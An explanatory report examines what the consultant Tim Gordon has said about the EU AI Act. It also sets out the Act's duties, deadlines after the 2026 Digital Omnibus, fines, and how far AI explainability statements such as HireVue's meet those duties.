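# Tim Gordon on the EU AI Act and what it means for business

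## Who is Tim Gordon, and what has he said about the EU AI Act?

Tim Gordon is a British adviser on artificial intelligence (AI). He co-founded the consultancy Best Practice AI and was chief executive of the Liberal Democrats, a centrist UK political party, from 2012 to 2017. He writes and speaks about how companies should govern the AI they build or buy. In that work he mentions European law only briefly, as a source of pressure on companies to explain their systems and check them for bias.

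The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on AI. It came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Deman (2026), in a thesis on the Act and discrimination, calls it the first legal instrument to regulate AI comprehensively, with distinct obligations for "high-risk" systems. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, explains in its guide *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025) that the Act is part of EU product safety law.

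A business's duties under the Act depend largely on whether it is a provider or a deployer. A provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system in its work. A software company that sells a tool for screening job applications is a provider, and an employer that uses it to screen applicants is a deployer. In a summary for clients, the law firm Bird & Bird (2024) notes that providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, must keep technical documentation, while deployers whose systems produce deepfakes have transparency obligations.

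### Career and commercial interest

Gordon studied at Cambridge, then took a master's degree at the College of Europe and an MBA at INSEAD, according to VoiceAmerica's *Tim Gordon*, a guest biography from an online radio network. He began his career at the *Financial Times*, then worked at the Boston Consulting Group and at companies backed by private equity. Best Practice AI's team page adds that he advised the UK's Deputy Prime Minister. Neither biography mentions legal training. His background is in management and politics, and his firm has brought in lawyers when its work depended on legal detail.

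Gordon has been at Best Practice AI since October 2017, according to The Org's *Tim Gordon*, an entry in a directory of company staff. The entry also lists a second company, Salus AI, which he co-founded in 2021. He began advising on AI strategy and governance in 2018, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Tim Gordon*. He is also a trustee of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, and was appointed on 13 November 2019, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees*, the official register entry.

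Best Practice AI sells advice to boards and senior executives. Slides from Best Practice AI (2021) list its services as strategy and business planning, education, support and coaching for AI projects, AI governance and risk management, due diligence for investors, and organisational design. Some customers, such as the hiring software company HireVue, make AI products, while others want to learn how to use them. The law firm Fox Williams, whose testimonial is on the company's home page, had a workshop on generative AI for its partners' conference.

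Gordon himself recommends one service in writing, the AI explainability statement. This is a public, non-technical document that sets out why and how an organisation uses an AI system, what data the system relies on and who oversees it. Best Practice AI helped to produce one for the health company Healthily in 2021 and another for HireVue in 2022, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reviewed both. A UK government page, *Developing an explainability statement for an AI-enabled medical symptom checker*, credits specialists at the law firm Simmons & Simmons and the barristers' chambers Fountain Court with some of the work on the Healthily statement.

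Best Practice AI therefore earns money from a remedy that its co-founder recommends. Gordon makes the recommendation openly, in a postscript to one of his essays, and the firm is open about selling the remedy. But a consultancy in AI governance gains whenever companies expect strict regulation, whatever the rules turn out to require. This is a reason to check his predictions about the law against the law itself, and to ask whether a cheaper document would do the same job, though not a reason to dismiss his advice.

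### The record, in order of date

Two catalogues on the firm's website, Best Practice AI's *Insights/Thought Leadership* and Best Practice AI's *Articles & Press*, give dates and subjects for most of Gordon's published work on AI. The items that could bear on European AI law are these:

- 2019: "Smoke and mirrors", an essay on AI bias in real cases, written before the European Commission proposed the Act.
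- April 2021: a letter to the *Financial Times*, "Artificial intelligence is an unforgiving mirror", on bias in AI as a reflection of human bias. The Commission published its proposal for the Act in the same month.
- December 2021: a second letter to the *Financial Times*, "Humans and machines should both up their game", on AI in hiring.
- March 2022: *Five reasons why your AI needs an Explainability Statement*, an essay with a forecast about new European rules.
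- March 2022: a post about his evidence to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, on the use of AI in companies.
- March 2022: a post about his visit to 10 Downing Street, on British AI policy.
- December 2022: Gordon's *Why "AI Bias" is a good thing* (2022), an essay with one sentence on new laws in the EU and the United States.
- 2023: a comment in a Tortoise Media article, "Mind your language models", and a discussion at INSEAD on the future of AI.
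- January 2024: two essays on AI and elections, one of which argues for a regulatory response in the UK.
- 2025: a letter to the *Financial Times*, "AI gives Britain the chance to be a content superpower".
- June 2025 to July 2026: *The Age of Intelligence*, a podcast that he presents with the INSEAD professor Theodoros Evgeniou.
- October 2025: a letter to the *Financial Times*, "The AI race: heads China wins, tails US society loses".
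- 2025 or later: an article for INSEAD Knowledge, the school's magazine, based on one of the podcast's episodes.

Only the two 2022 essays are known to mention European AI legislation, each in a single sentence. The March essay predicts that further AI regulation in Europe "will be based on the principle of enhanced transparency". It also cites the EU's existing data protection law (the GDPR) and court rulings in the Netherlands and Italy on companies that manage workers by algorithm. In December Gordon wrote that new laws "in the EU, California or New York" would remind managers that others were watching for bias, and would lead to reputational damage and regulatory action.

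Neither essay names the Act, which was still a proposal at the time. The March sentence was partly right as a forecast. The adopted law requires transparency from both providers and deployers, but it is organised around risk, so a company that had worked only on transparency would have prepared for only part of it. Deman argues that the law is best understood as a product-safety regulation.

There is no known signed piece in which Gordon goes through the Act's risk tiers, duties or deadlines, and no known letter, interview, INSEAD article or public post in which he comments directly on the Act as adopted. He could naturally have done so in his 2025 letters, since the Act was by then in force, but their headlines suggest they are about Britain's prospects in content and the contest between China and the United States. Gordon (2025) signed the second letter, *The AI race*, on 13 October as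 a partner at Best Practice AI.

Gordon's published remarks on related subjects don't show what he thinks of the Act. Someone who thinks biased algorithms can be useful evidence of human prejudice might welcome the Act's rules on data or think them misdirected, and someone who wants rules for AI in British elections may or may not want the EU to classify hiring software as high-risk.

Gordon's parliamentary evidence carries less weight than it might seem to, because he gave it to an all-party parliamentary group, an informal association of members of both Houses with no official standing in Parliament. The firm's team page nevertheless describes the group as Parliament's "AI scrutiny committee". In *Tim Gordon, Founder at Best Practice AI gave evidence*, Greenman (2022) reports that the session concerned the state of AI adoption in companies. The post's only quotation is about the UK's need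 to decide what it wants from AI before it can compete at full capacity. Greenman (2022) also reports, in *Tim Gordon, Co-Founder & Partner at Best Practice AI*, that Gordon helped to design an "AI 101" toolkit to brief policymakers. Gordon's Downing Street visit was also about Britain. In *Best Practice AI Founder Tim Gordon Visits Number 10*, Gordon (2022) wrote that he had gone to share his views on the UK's approach. The firm's website dates all three posts and the explainability essay 23 March 2022, so some of the events may have taken place earlier.

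In December 2021, Gordon wrote a letter answering a column by Sarah O'Connor about AI in recruitment. He argued that people hold AI to a standard they would never apply to human interviewers, who can be biased, lazy and unsympathetic. Recruitment later became one of the Act's high-risk uses. Three months after the letter, HireVue published an explainability statement that Gordon's firm had supported. His argument may be a good one, but he made it as a partner in a firm with business in that market.

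### Which views count as his

Gordon's name appears near a good deal of material that he did not write or may not have written. Best Practice AI has two founders, Gordon and Greenman, who publish on the same subjects. An unsigned page on the firm's website is therefore evidence only of what the firm tells its customers. This applies to the firm's unsigned answer on what the Act requires of businesses. It also applies to the 2021 slides, which cover the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, quote the Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, on building trust in AI, and name only Greenman as a contact.

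It is less clear who wrote the March 2022 essay, because the firm has credited it to two different people. The version on its website carries Greenman's name, while the catalogue lists the version on the blogging platform Medium as Gordon's. The forecast about European transparency rules is best treated as the firm's view, though Gordon probably wrote it. He supports explainability statements in either case, since he ends the December 2022 essay by recommending one. That essay is more clearly his, because the firm credits it to him and the account name on the post is "tim5401".

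Gordon signs letters to the *Financial Times* as a partner in the firm but writes for *Prospect* in a personal capacity, according to his author page there. He also sits on the board of Full Fact, whose positions on technology and regulation are not necessarily his.

The podcast needs the most care because its published summaries mostly recount the guest's argument, often in blunt sentences without attribution. In each episode of *The Age Of Intelligence*, Gordon and Evgeniou interview a guest and then hold a short debrief between themselves. The line "Regulation can't create an industry", from a March 2026 summary, is the position of their guest, the competition economist Cristina Caffarra, who was talking about antitrust and platform rules. Read alone, it could be mistaken for Gordon's view of EU regulation. Likewise, the June 2026 episode on AI governance gives the views of Ray Eitel-Porter,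 who formerly led responsible AI work at the consultancy Accenture, and the July episode on Europe's prospects gives those of Prince Constantijn of the Netherlands.

No episode summary from June 2025 to July 2026 mentions the EU AI Act by name. The INSEAD Knowledge article *Can AI Help Build Smarter Humans?* carries Evgeniou and Gordon's byline, but the opinions in it are those of Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wants AI to support human thinking instead of replacing it. Choosing a guest shows that Gordon finds the guest's argument worth hearing, but only his own words could show that he agrees with it. Those would most likely be in the debriefs, where the hosts react to what they have heard.

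## What does the Act require of a business, including a British one, and by when?

A provider's or deployer's obligations depend on what the AI system is for. A company that uses AI to filter spam has almost none. One that sells software for ranking job applicants must document, test and register it. Many of the rules already apply, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the most demanding ones, which cover high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the earliest.

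### The risk tiers

The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk. The top level covers nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. A call centre, for instance, may not use software that infers from its agents' voices whether they are bored or angry. *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Matheson, notes an exception for medical and safety purposes, such as monitoring a pilot's tiredness.

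The new ninth ban covers AI that produces realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also applies it to suppliers of general image generators who lack adequate safeguards, if such output is foreseeable and reproducible. A business that merely uses an image generator breaks the ban only if it sets out to make such material.

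The next tier covers high-risk systems, which are of two kinds. The first is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery. The second is a system with a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting CVs or scoring applicants for credit. The Omnibus narrowed the first kind. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. AI in industrial machinery now falls mainly under the EU's machinery law.

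Some Annex III systems are exempt from the high-risk tier because they do only a narrow or preparatory task, such as putting CVs into a common format. The provider must still record its reasons for claiming the exemption and register the system. A system that profiles people is never exempt, and this includes a tool that ranks applicants on their likely performance.

The next level down covers systems subject to transparency duties. Matheson's example is a customer service chatbot, whose provider must make sure customers know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers of generative AI must mark its output in machine-readable form, and a business that publishes a deepfake must say so. According to Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, the Commission adopted its final guidelines on these duties on 20 July 2026.

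Everything else, such as a spam filter, carries no specific duties. But providers and deployers in every tier must address AI literacy, meaning their staff's ability to understand the systems they work with. The original text required them to ensure a sufficient level of it as far as they could. Since the Omnibus, they have only had to take measures to support it, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

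### What high-risk status involves

Most of the work falls on the provider. Articles 9 to 15 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) contain the main requirements, which for a CV-ranking tool come to this:

- **Risk management (Article 9).** The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from misuse, and reduces them. It repeats the exercise throughout the system's life.
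- **Data (Article 10).** The data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The provider must look for bias, which could arise if most of the successful applicants in the training data were men.
- **Technical documentation (Article 11).** The provider writes a file showing that the system complies, and keeps it up to date. The file is for the authorities and is not a public document.
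- **Logs (Article 12).** The system must record events automatically.
- **Instructions (Article 13).** The employer must receive enough information to interpret the rankings and know the tool's limits.
- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The design must allow a person to understand, monitor and override the system.
- **Performance (Article 15).** The tool needs appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

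The provider also needs a quality management system and must put the AI system through a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements. For recruitment and credit scoring, the provider does this check itself. Outside bodies do it mainly for some biometric systems and for regulated products. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. Once the system is on sale, the provider has to monitor it and report serious incidents.

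The Omnibus allows small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and "small mid-caps", the next size up, to provide their technical documentation on a simplified form. SMEs without partner or linked companies may also use a simpler quality management system.

For now, a provider has to interpret much of this on its own. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports one published standard, on quality management, and describes the rest as still under development. A company can't yet consult a standard to find out how representative its data must be.

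The deployer's duties, mostly in Article 26, are lighter, but buying a compliant product isn't enough to meet them. An employer that uses the tool must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If it controls the input data, it must check that the data suit the system's purpose. It must monitor the system and keep the logs for at least six months. If a serious risk appears, it must suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Before using the system on existing staff, it must tell them and their representatives.

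Some deployers must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use (Article 27). These are mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and businesses that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer is exempt. But an employer that puts its own name on a high-risk tool, or substantially modifies it, becomes its provider and takes on a provider's longer list of duties.

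The Omnibus also changed the law on checking for bias, the subject of Gordon's December 2022 essay. An employer checking whether a tool marks down applicants from ethnic minorities may need data on ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The original Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use such data for this purpose. The new Article 4a also lets deployers, and providers of other systems and models, use it where the check is strictly necessary and no other data would do, though it doesn't oblige them to check.

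### General-purpose models

The companies that make large language models have a separate set of duties, whatever their customers do with the models. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give information to companies that build the model into their own products;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
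- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can also designate a model on other criteria, which are listed in Annex XIII (EU-OSHA, 2024). Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models against theft and attack.

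Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. *AI Act*, a timeline by the law firm Arendt, records that the Commission and the member states' AI Board confirmed the code as adequate on 1 August 2025. According to the Parliament's briefing, the code, unlike a harmonised standard, gives no presumption of conformity.

Few of the companies Gordon's firm advises are likely to train such models, but many will build on them. A company that builds a CV-ranking tool on another company's language model is the provider of a high-risk system, and can't describe the tool properly without the model maker's help. The Act requires a written agreement between the two on information and technical access. The Omnibus made breaches of that duty subject to fines.

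### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start. According to its preamble, it delayed them because standards and the member states' preparations were late. The dates below come from the amended law and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What applies from then | Original date |
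|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight bans | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties (Article 50) and the start of enforcement for rules already in force | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on non-consensual sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | New rule |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of output from generative AI systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
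| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 |

*EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives the same new date for regulated products and the same December deadline for marking older systems' output. Guides from before July 2026 are unreliable on the high-risk dates. For example, Matheson's October 2024 guide gives the old date of August 2027 for regulated products.

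If a high-risk system is already on the market when the duties start, the Act will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus explains that the test is when the first unit of a given type and model reached the EU market, so a provider could keep selling an unchanged CV-ranking tool after December 2027 without meeting the new requirements. That may help machine makers more than software companies, which can hardly leave a product unchanged for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

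Businesses also lack final guidance on which systems are high-risk. The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish it. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May, with examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not, and the consultation closed on 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's blog post, says the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. No final version is known to have appeared by early December. Even the final version will not be binding. The introductory part of the draft, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

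### Two London companies

The Act can apply to a British business even though Britain is outside the EU. Article 2, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, covers providers that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, and deployers based in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the output of their system "is used in the Union".

If a London company develops a CV-ranking tool and sells it under its own name to an employer in Germany, the London company is the provider and the German employer is the deployer. The provider must meet all the high-risk requirements, just as a company in Munich would. Because it is outside the EU, it must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before it puts the tool on the market there. The representative keeps the compliance documents and deals with regulators. The duty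 to appoint a representative, like the other duties for Annex III systems, starts on 2 December 2027.

A London employer that buys such a tool and uses it to fill a job in Paris is a deployer outside the EU, so whether the Act applies depends on where it uses the output. If a manager in the Paris office picks interviewees from the ranked list, that is clearly in France. If the company hires through a French subsidiary that uses the tool itself, the subsidiary is a deployer in the EU, and where it uses the output doesn't matter. The position is less clear if staff in London read the list and make the choice. A lawyer could argue that the use then takes place in Britain, but the result is an appointment in Paris, and the employer would be wise to assume that the Act applies.

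The Act's wording adds to the doubt. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024), an article in the journal *Data Protection Ireland*, points out that the preamble refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while Article 2 has only "used". The difference hardly affects this employer, which knows where the job is, but it could affect the tool's supplier. A company that sold only to British customers, and never expected anyone to use its product to hire in France, might be covered under Article 2's wording but not the preamble's. A preamble can guide a court's reading of EU law but can't override an article.

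The London employer must carry out the deployer's duties under the Act, including telling applicants that it uses AI to assess them. It doesn't need to appoint an EU representative, because that duty falls on providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

### Fines

A provider or deployer that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For SMEs, the limit is the lower of the two. Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems* (2026), a note from a UK law firm, gives the €15 million as about £13 million.

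For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum fine is €30 million, because 3% of its turnover is more than €15 million and the higher figure applies. For an SME the lower figure applies, so one with a turnover of €40 million faces a fine of at most 3%, or €1.2 million. Under the rule for large companies, its maximum would be €15 million, more than a third of its turnover.

To count as an SME, a company must have fewer than 250 staff, however low its turnover, and it may have to include the staff of companies it is linked to. Until July 2026 a company with a turnover of €40 million and 300 employees would have faced the €15 million maximum. The Omnibus extended the lower maximum to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 staff, so this company's maximum is now €1.2 million as well. The extension doesn't cover the banned practices, for which the standard maximum is €35 million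 or 7% of turnover. Actual fines can be lower than these maximums, and the authorities must consider the gravity and duration of the breach when they set one.

### What Gordon's firm tells businesses

*How will the EU AI Act affect businesses*, an unsigned page on Best Practice AI's website, correctly describes the Act's broad effects on companies that operate or sell in Europe. It identifies high-risk systems and general-purpose models as the main sources of new obligations, and warns of penalties and of duties for suppliers to cooperate more closely. It also predicts a ban on sexual deepfakes and easier rules for industrial uses, and the Omnibus introduced both.

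Its dates are outdated. The copy stored on 30 November 2026 still gave August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties, described the delay as "proposed" and listed the amendments as expected to be final by April 2026. The Omnibus had already been in force for four months when that copy was stored. A company that relied on the answer might think it was already in breach of rules that don't start until December 2027, and pay for urgent help it didn't need.

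The answer also leaves out much that a business selling into Europe would want to know. It doesn't distinguish providers from deployers, explain when a company outside the EU needs a representative, or give figures for fines. It also doesn't mention the transparency duties, which have applied since August and affect any company with a customer chatbot. It describes the Commission's AI Office as overseeing market surveillance, but the Office supervises only some AI systems, mainly those whose provider also made the underlying model and those built into the largest online platforms. National authorities supervise most others, including a typical CV-ranking tool.

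The page is labelled "From our corpus" and lists 18 sources. Several are newsletter items from when the amendments were still being negotiated, which may be why the dates are wrong.

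## Would the explainability statement he recommends satisfy the Act?

An explainability statement would not satisfy the Act on its own. The Act requires a technical file for the authorities, instructions for the company that uses the system, notice to the people affected and, on request, an explanation of an individual decision, but it does not require a public document of this kind. A company that has written a good statement will already have some of the material for each requirement.

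### The five reasons

The March 2022 essay that Best Practice AI has credited to both its founders makes the fullest case for statements. In the version under Greenman's name, the first reason is that the GDPR requires a company to be able to explain fully automated decisions that have legal or other significant effects on people. The second is that writing a statement makes the staff who build the AI, supply the data, follow the regulations and deal with customers discuss the system together, which they have often never done. The third is that customers like to know the information exists, particularly business customers who will use the algorithm on their own customers.

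The fourth reason is the courts. The essay cites rulings on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola in the Netherlands and the delivery companies Deliveroo and Glovo in Italy, and concludes that a company whose AI affects people's employment rights "had better be able to explain what is going on". Best Practice AI's catalogue describes the Dutch ruling, by Amsterdam's District Court in March 2021, as the first by any court on explainable AI. The essay treats all four companies' cases as court rulings, but Healthily (2021), announcing its own statement, referred more carefully to "court cases and regulatory decisions", naming Foodinho, Glovo's Italian subsidiary. The cases predate the Act, so they can't show what would satisfy it.

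The fifth reason is that China, New York and California were moving in the same direction, and here Gordon adds his forecast about transparency in Europe. The Act does require transparency, but divides it among several documents for different readers, who rarely include the public.

### How a statement is made

Healthily makes a symptom checker. Users enter their symptoms, answer some questions and receive a report on possible causes and next steps. On 20 September 2021, Healthily published the explainability statement that Best Practice AI had helped prepare.

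The firm's case study, *Developing an explainability statement for an AI-enabled medical symptom checker*, describes the statement as a list of questions with plain answers, including how the company developed and tested the system and how it updates it. The firm expects the client to have done some of the work already, such as a bias audit, and the client has to document its governance and risk management. The outside team then points out gaps. The statement was meant to help with four articles of the GDPR, which Simmons & Simmons' *Simmons advises on world's first AI Explainability Statement* lists as 13, 14, 15 and 22. The first three cover what a company must tell people about its use of their data, and Article 22 covers automated decisions.

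One limitation acknowledged in the case study is that a statement builds on a company's existing tools and processes. It can propose improvements, but "it cannot make them happen". That is a large limitation under a product-safety law. If the team discovered that nobody had tested a symptom checker on older patients, they could disclose the gap in the statement, but someone would still have to run the test.

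HireVue's statement took about a year to produce. In *Hirevue's AI Explainability Statement, An HR industry first*, the company's chief data scientist, Zuloaga (2022), writes that it answered structured questions from Best Practice AI about its design principles, its data, how it measures bias and how candidates use the system. HireVue did this voluntarily, but Zuloaga thought regulators might come to require such statements. He gave the EU's draft AI law as perhaps the best example, though the adopted Act contains no such requirement.

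HireVue has since published a detailed update, *AI Explainability Statement* (2025). The company's main product scores recorded job interviews. Software from a supplier, Rev.ai, transcribes the candidate's answer, a language model turns the transcript into a list of numbers, and a scoring model rates the answer on a competency such as adaptability. HireVue has models for 19 competencies and says they use only the candidate's words, ignoring facial expressions, body language and tone of voice. This matters because the Act bans emotion recognition at work.

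HireVue trained the scoring models on ratings by about 60 people, with two or three of them marking each answer. On average, the models' scores correlate with the human ratings at 0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Squaring that gives 0.48, so the models account for a little under half of the variation in the ratings. The correlation measures how well the software imitates HireVue's raters, not whether the candidates who scored well went on to do the job well.

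HireVue checks for bias using the American "four-fifths rule", among other tests. If half of the male candidates pass an assessment, the rule treats a pass rate below 40% for women as possible evidence of discrimination. When a model fails, HireVue adjusts the variables responsible and tests it again.

### What the ICO's review amounted to

The published version of Healthily's statement reflects feedback from the ICO. The regulator also "welcomed" its publication as an example of how to apply the ICO's guidance on explaining AI decisions. *Simmons & Simmons and Fountain Court advise on 'world first' AI explainability statement*, in the trade publication The Global Legal Post, reports that the statement went to the ICO for "review and comments". None of these accounts reports that the ICO tested the symptom checker, approved it or certified that it complied with the law.

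The evidence for HireVue is weaker. HireVue's launch announcement (2022) says the ICO reviewed the statement but doesn't quote the regulator. Best Practice AI's catalogue calls the statement the world's first to be reviewed by a regulator. That can't be right, because Healthily's came out six months earlier.

Commenting on a document is also very different from examining how a company works. The ICO later reported on providers of recruitment AI, and Simmons & Simmons' *AI in recruitment* describes some of the findings. At least one provider claimed only that its accuracy was "at least better than random". Providers also commonly inferred candidates' gender and ethnicity from other data to monitor bias, and the ICO considered these inferences too inaccurate to comply with data protection law. A public statement can clearly describe bias monitoring that the company does badly.

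Even a formal ICO approval would settle nothing under the Act, which authorities in the EU enforce.

### The technical file and the instructions

HireVue's tool is a good test of the advice because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The company stresses that the employer always makes the final decision. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, that doesn't take the tool out of the high-risk tier, because classification depends on a system's intended purpose, not on whether a person is involved.

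HireVue points out that most of the GDPR's obligations fall on its customers, because it only processes candidates' data on their behalf. Under the Act, most fall on HireVue, which describes itself as a provider in its 2025 statement. A statement designed to help employers with the GDPR was therefore written mainly for the party with fewer obligations under the Act.

The European Commission's *Article 11*, an online copy of the amended text, requires the technical file to contain at least the items listed in the European Commission's *Annex IV*. HireVue's statement summarises several of these items, including the system's general logic, the models HireVue bought or adapted, where the training data came from and how people labelled it.

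The technical file must go much further than the public statement and include test logs, test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, software versions, the computing resources used, cybersecurity measures and decisions about trade-offs. HireVue tells the public that it balances accurate scores against small differences between demographic groups, but an inspector would need to see what it decided for each model and why. On cybersecurity, HireVue says little more publicly than that its protections are "state of the art". A company has good reason not to publish more, which is one reason a public document can't double as the technical file.

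The instructions for deployers are a closer match. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what they must contain. (The Healthily statement was meant to serve the GDPR's Article 13, which is about informing the people whose data a company collects.) HireVue's statement gives the tool's purpose, a measure of its accuracy, a description of the training data and some results for particular groups. For example, it reports that Rev.ai gets 7–10% of words wrong across white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, compared with 15–30% for rival services. It also recommends settings, such as showing recruiters broad result tiers and hiding the numerical scores.

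An employer would still need more information to use the tool properly. The instructions must cover foreseeable misuse, human oversight measures, maintenance and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. They must also describe the specific system the employer is buying. An average correlation across all of HireVue's scoring models is of limited use to a company assessing only teamwork and communication, and error rates for English are of little use to one interviewing in German. HireVue's training for recruiters and its reports on candidates could supply some of the missing information.

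### What applicants are entitled to know

Paragraph 11 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer, not HireVue, to tell applicants about the system. A document on a supplier's website doesn't meet this duty, since most applicants will never look there.

HireVue has a shorter text, a consent notice, that serves this purpose better. Candidates see it before an AI-scored assessment, and it explains where and why the employer uses AI, how the AI evaluates answers and who makes the final decision. They can refuse AI scoring and have a recruiter mark the same interview by hand. For this duty, a notice of a page or less is cheaper than an explainability statement and more likely to reach the right person.

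Article 86 is harder to satisfy. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer for an explanation if the deployer used a listed high-risk system's output to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also believe that the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The GDPR duty in the March 2022 essay concerns fully automated decisions, but Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output, so an employer can't avoid it by having a recruiter make the final decision.

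*What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the British regulator, the ICO, separates general explanations of process, which show that a company designed and used a system responsibly, from individual explanations of outcome, which give the reasoning behind a particular result. HireVue's statement is almost entirely about process.

Suppose an employer rejects a woman after a HireVue interview and she asks why. The statement could help the employer describe how the software scored her answers. But she couldn't learn from it that she came in the bottom tier for adaptability, that recruiters watched only the top-tier interviews, or that she would have been ruled out anyway because she lacked a required qualification. HireVue can produce a feedback report on a candidate's performance, which comes closer to answering her question, but employers can switch it off, and it covers the assessment,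 not the employer's decision. HireVue tells candidates to raise any challenge with the employer.

It is unsettled how much detail she could demand. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively. On that view, "you scored low on adaptability" would probably not be enough. Austria's social affairs ministry likewise says in *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses, that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. An article from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, is more doubtful about the right's practical effect, because a similar right already exists under the GDPR and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same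 right.

It is also unclear when the right begins. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the Omnibus delay is limited to Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Read literally, the Act's amended dates, reprinted in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, mean that Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

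An employer would have two good answers to that reading. The rules that define a high-risk system are also in the postponed part of the Act, and the exemption for unchanged systems already on the market may cover the tool. HireVue updates its models about once a year, so the exemption may not apply for long, although not every update will count as a significant change. It would be sensible for employers that use such tools to work out now how they would answer a request.

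### What the provider still has to do

Most of a provider's other duties involve running and checking the system, and a public statement can only describe that work. The table compares HireVue's statement with some of the main duties, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces from the amended Act.

| Duty | What HireVue's 2025 statement offers | What remains |
|---|---|---|
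| Risk management | A discussion of bias, unusual candidates and disability | A continuing process that also covers foreseeable misuse |
| Data governance | The source of the data and the mix of people in them | Proof that the data suit the people the tool will assess |
| Testing | Average accuracy, methods for checking bias and summaries of outside audits | Full results for each system, with signed reports |
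| Quality management | The teams responsible for monitoring and errors | A documented system that meets Article 17 |
| Monitoring after sale | Checks for bias, usually yearly, if customers supply the data | A monitoring plan and reports of serious incidents |
| Conformity assessment | Nothing equivalent | The assessment, declaration, CE mark and registration |

The outside audits deserve some weight. One, by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". But HireVue commissioned the audits, and they did not test the tool against the Act's requirements.

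A public statement also has a different purpose from a compliance record. HireVue's statement includes a passage on cost savings for customers and calls built-in bias "more of a perceived than actual risk". Even if that is a fair judgement of its product, Article 9 requires the provider to show how it identified and reduced the risk.

### The case for writing one anyway

The best defence of Gordon is that nobody promised compliance with the Act. The essay says only that a statement "may protect you from the law". In the postscript to his December 2022 essay, which Best Practice AI republished, Gordon wrote that a statement would "help drive the right discovery, governance and regulatory action". Discovery is a real benefit, because a company can't write a technical file if it doesn't know where its training data came from, who labelled them or which supplier's model is inside the product.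 HireVue had to answer questions on most of these subjects to produce its statement. Best Practice AI's case study presents the exercise as preparation for future rules and gives the Act as an example.

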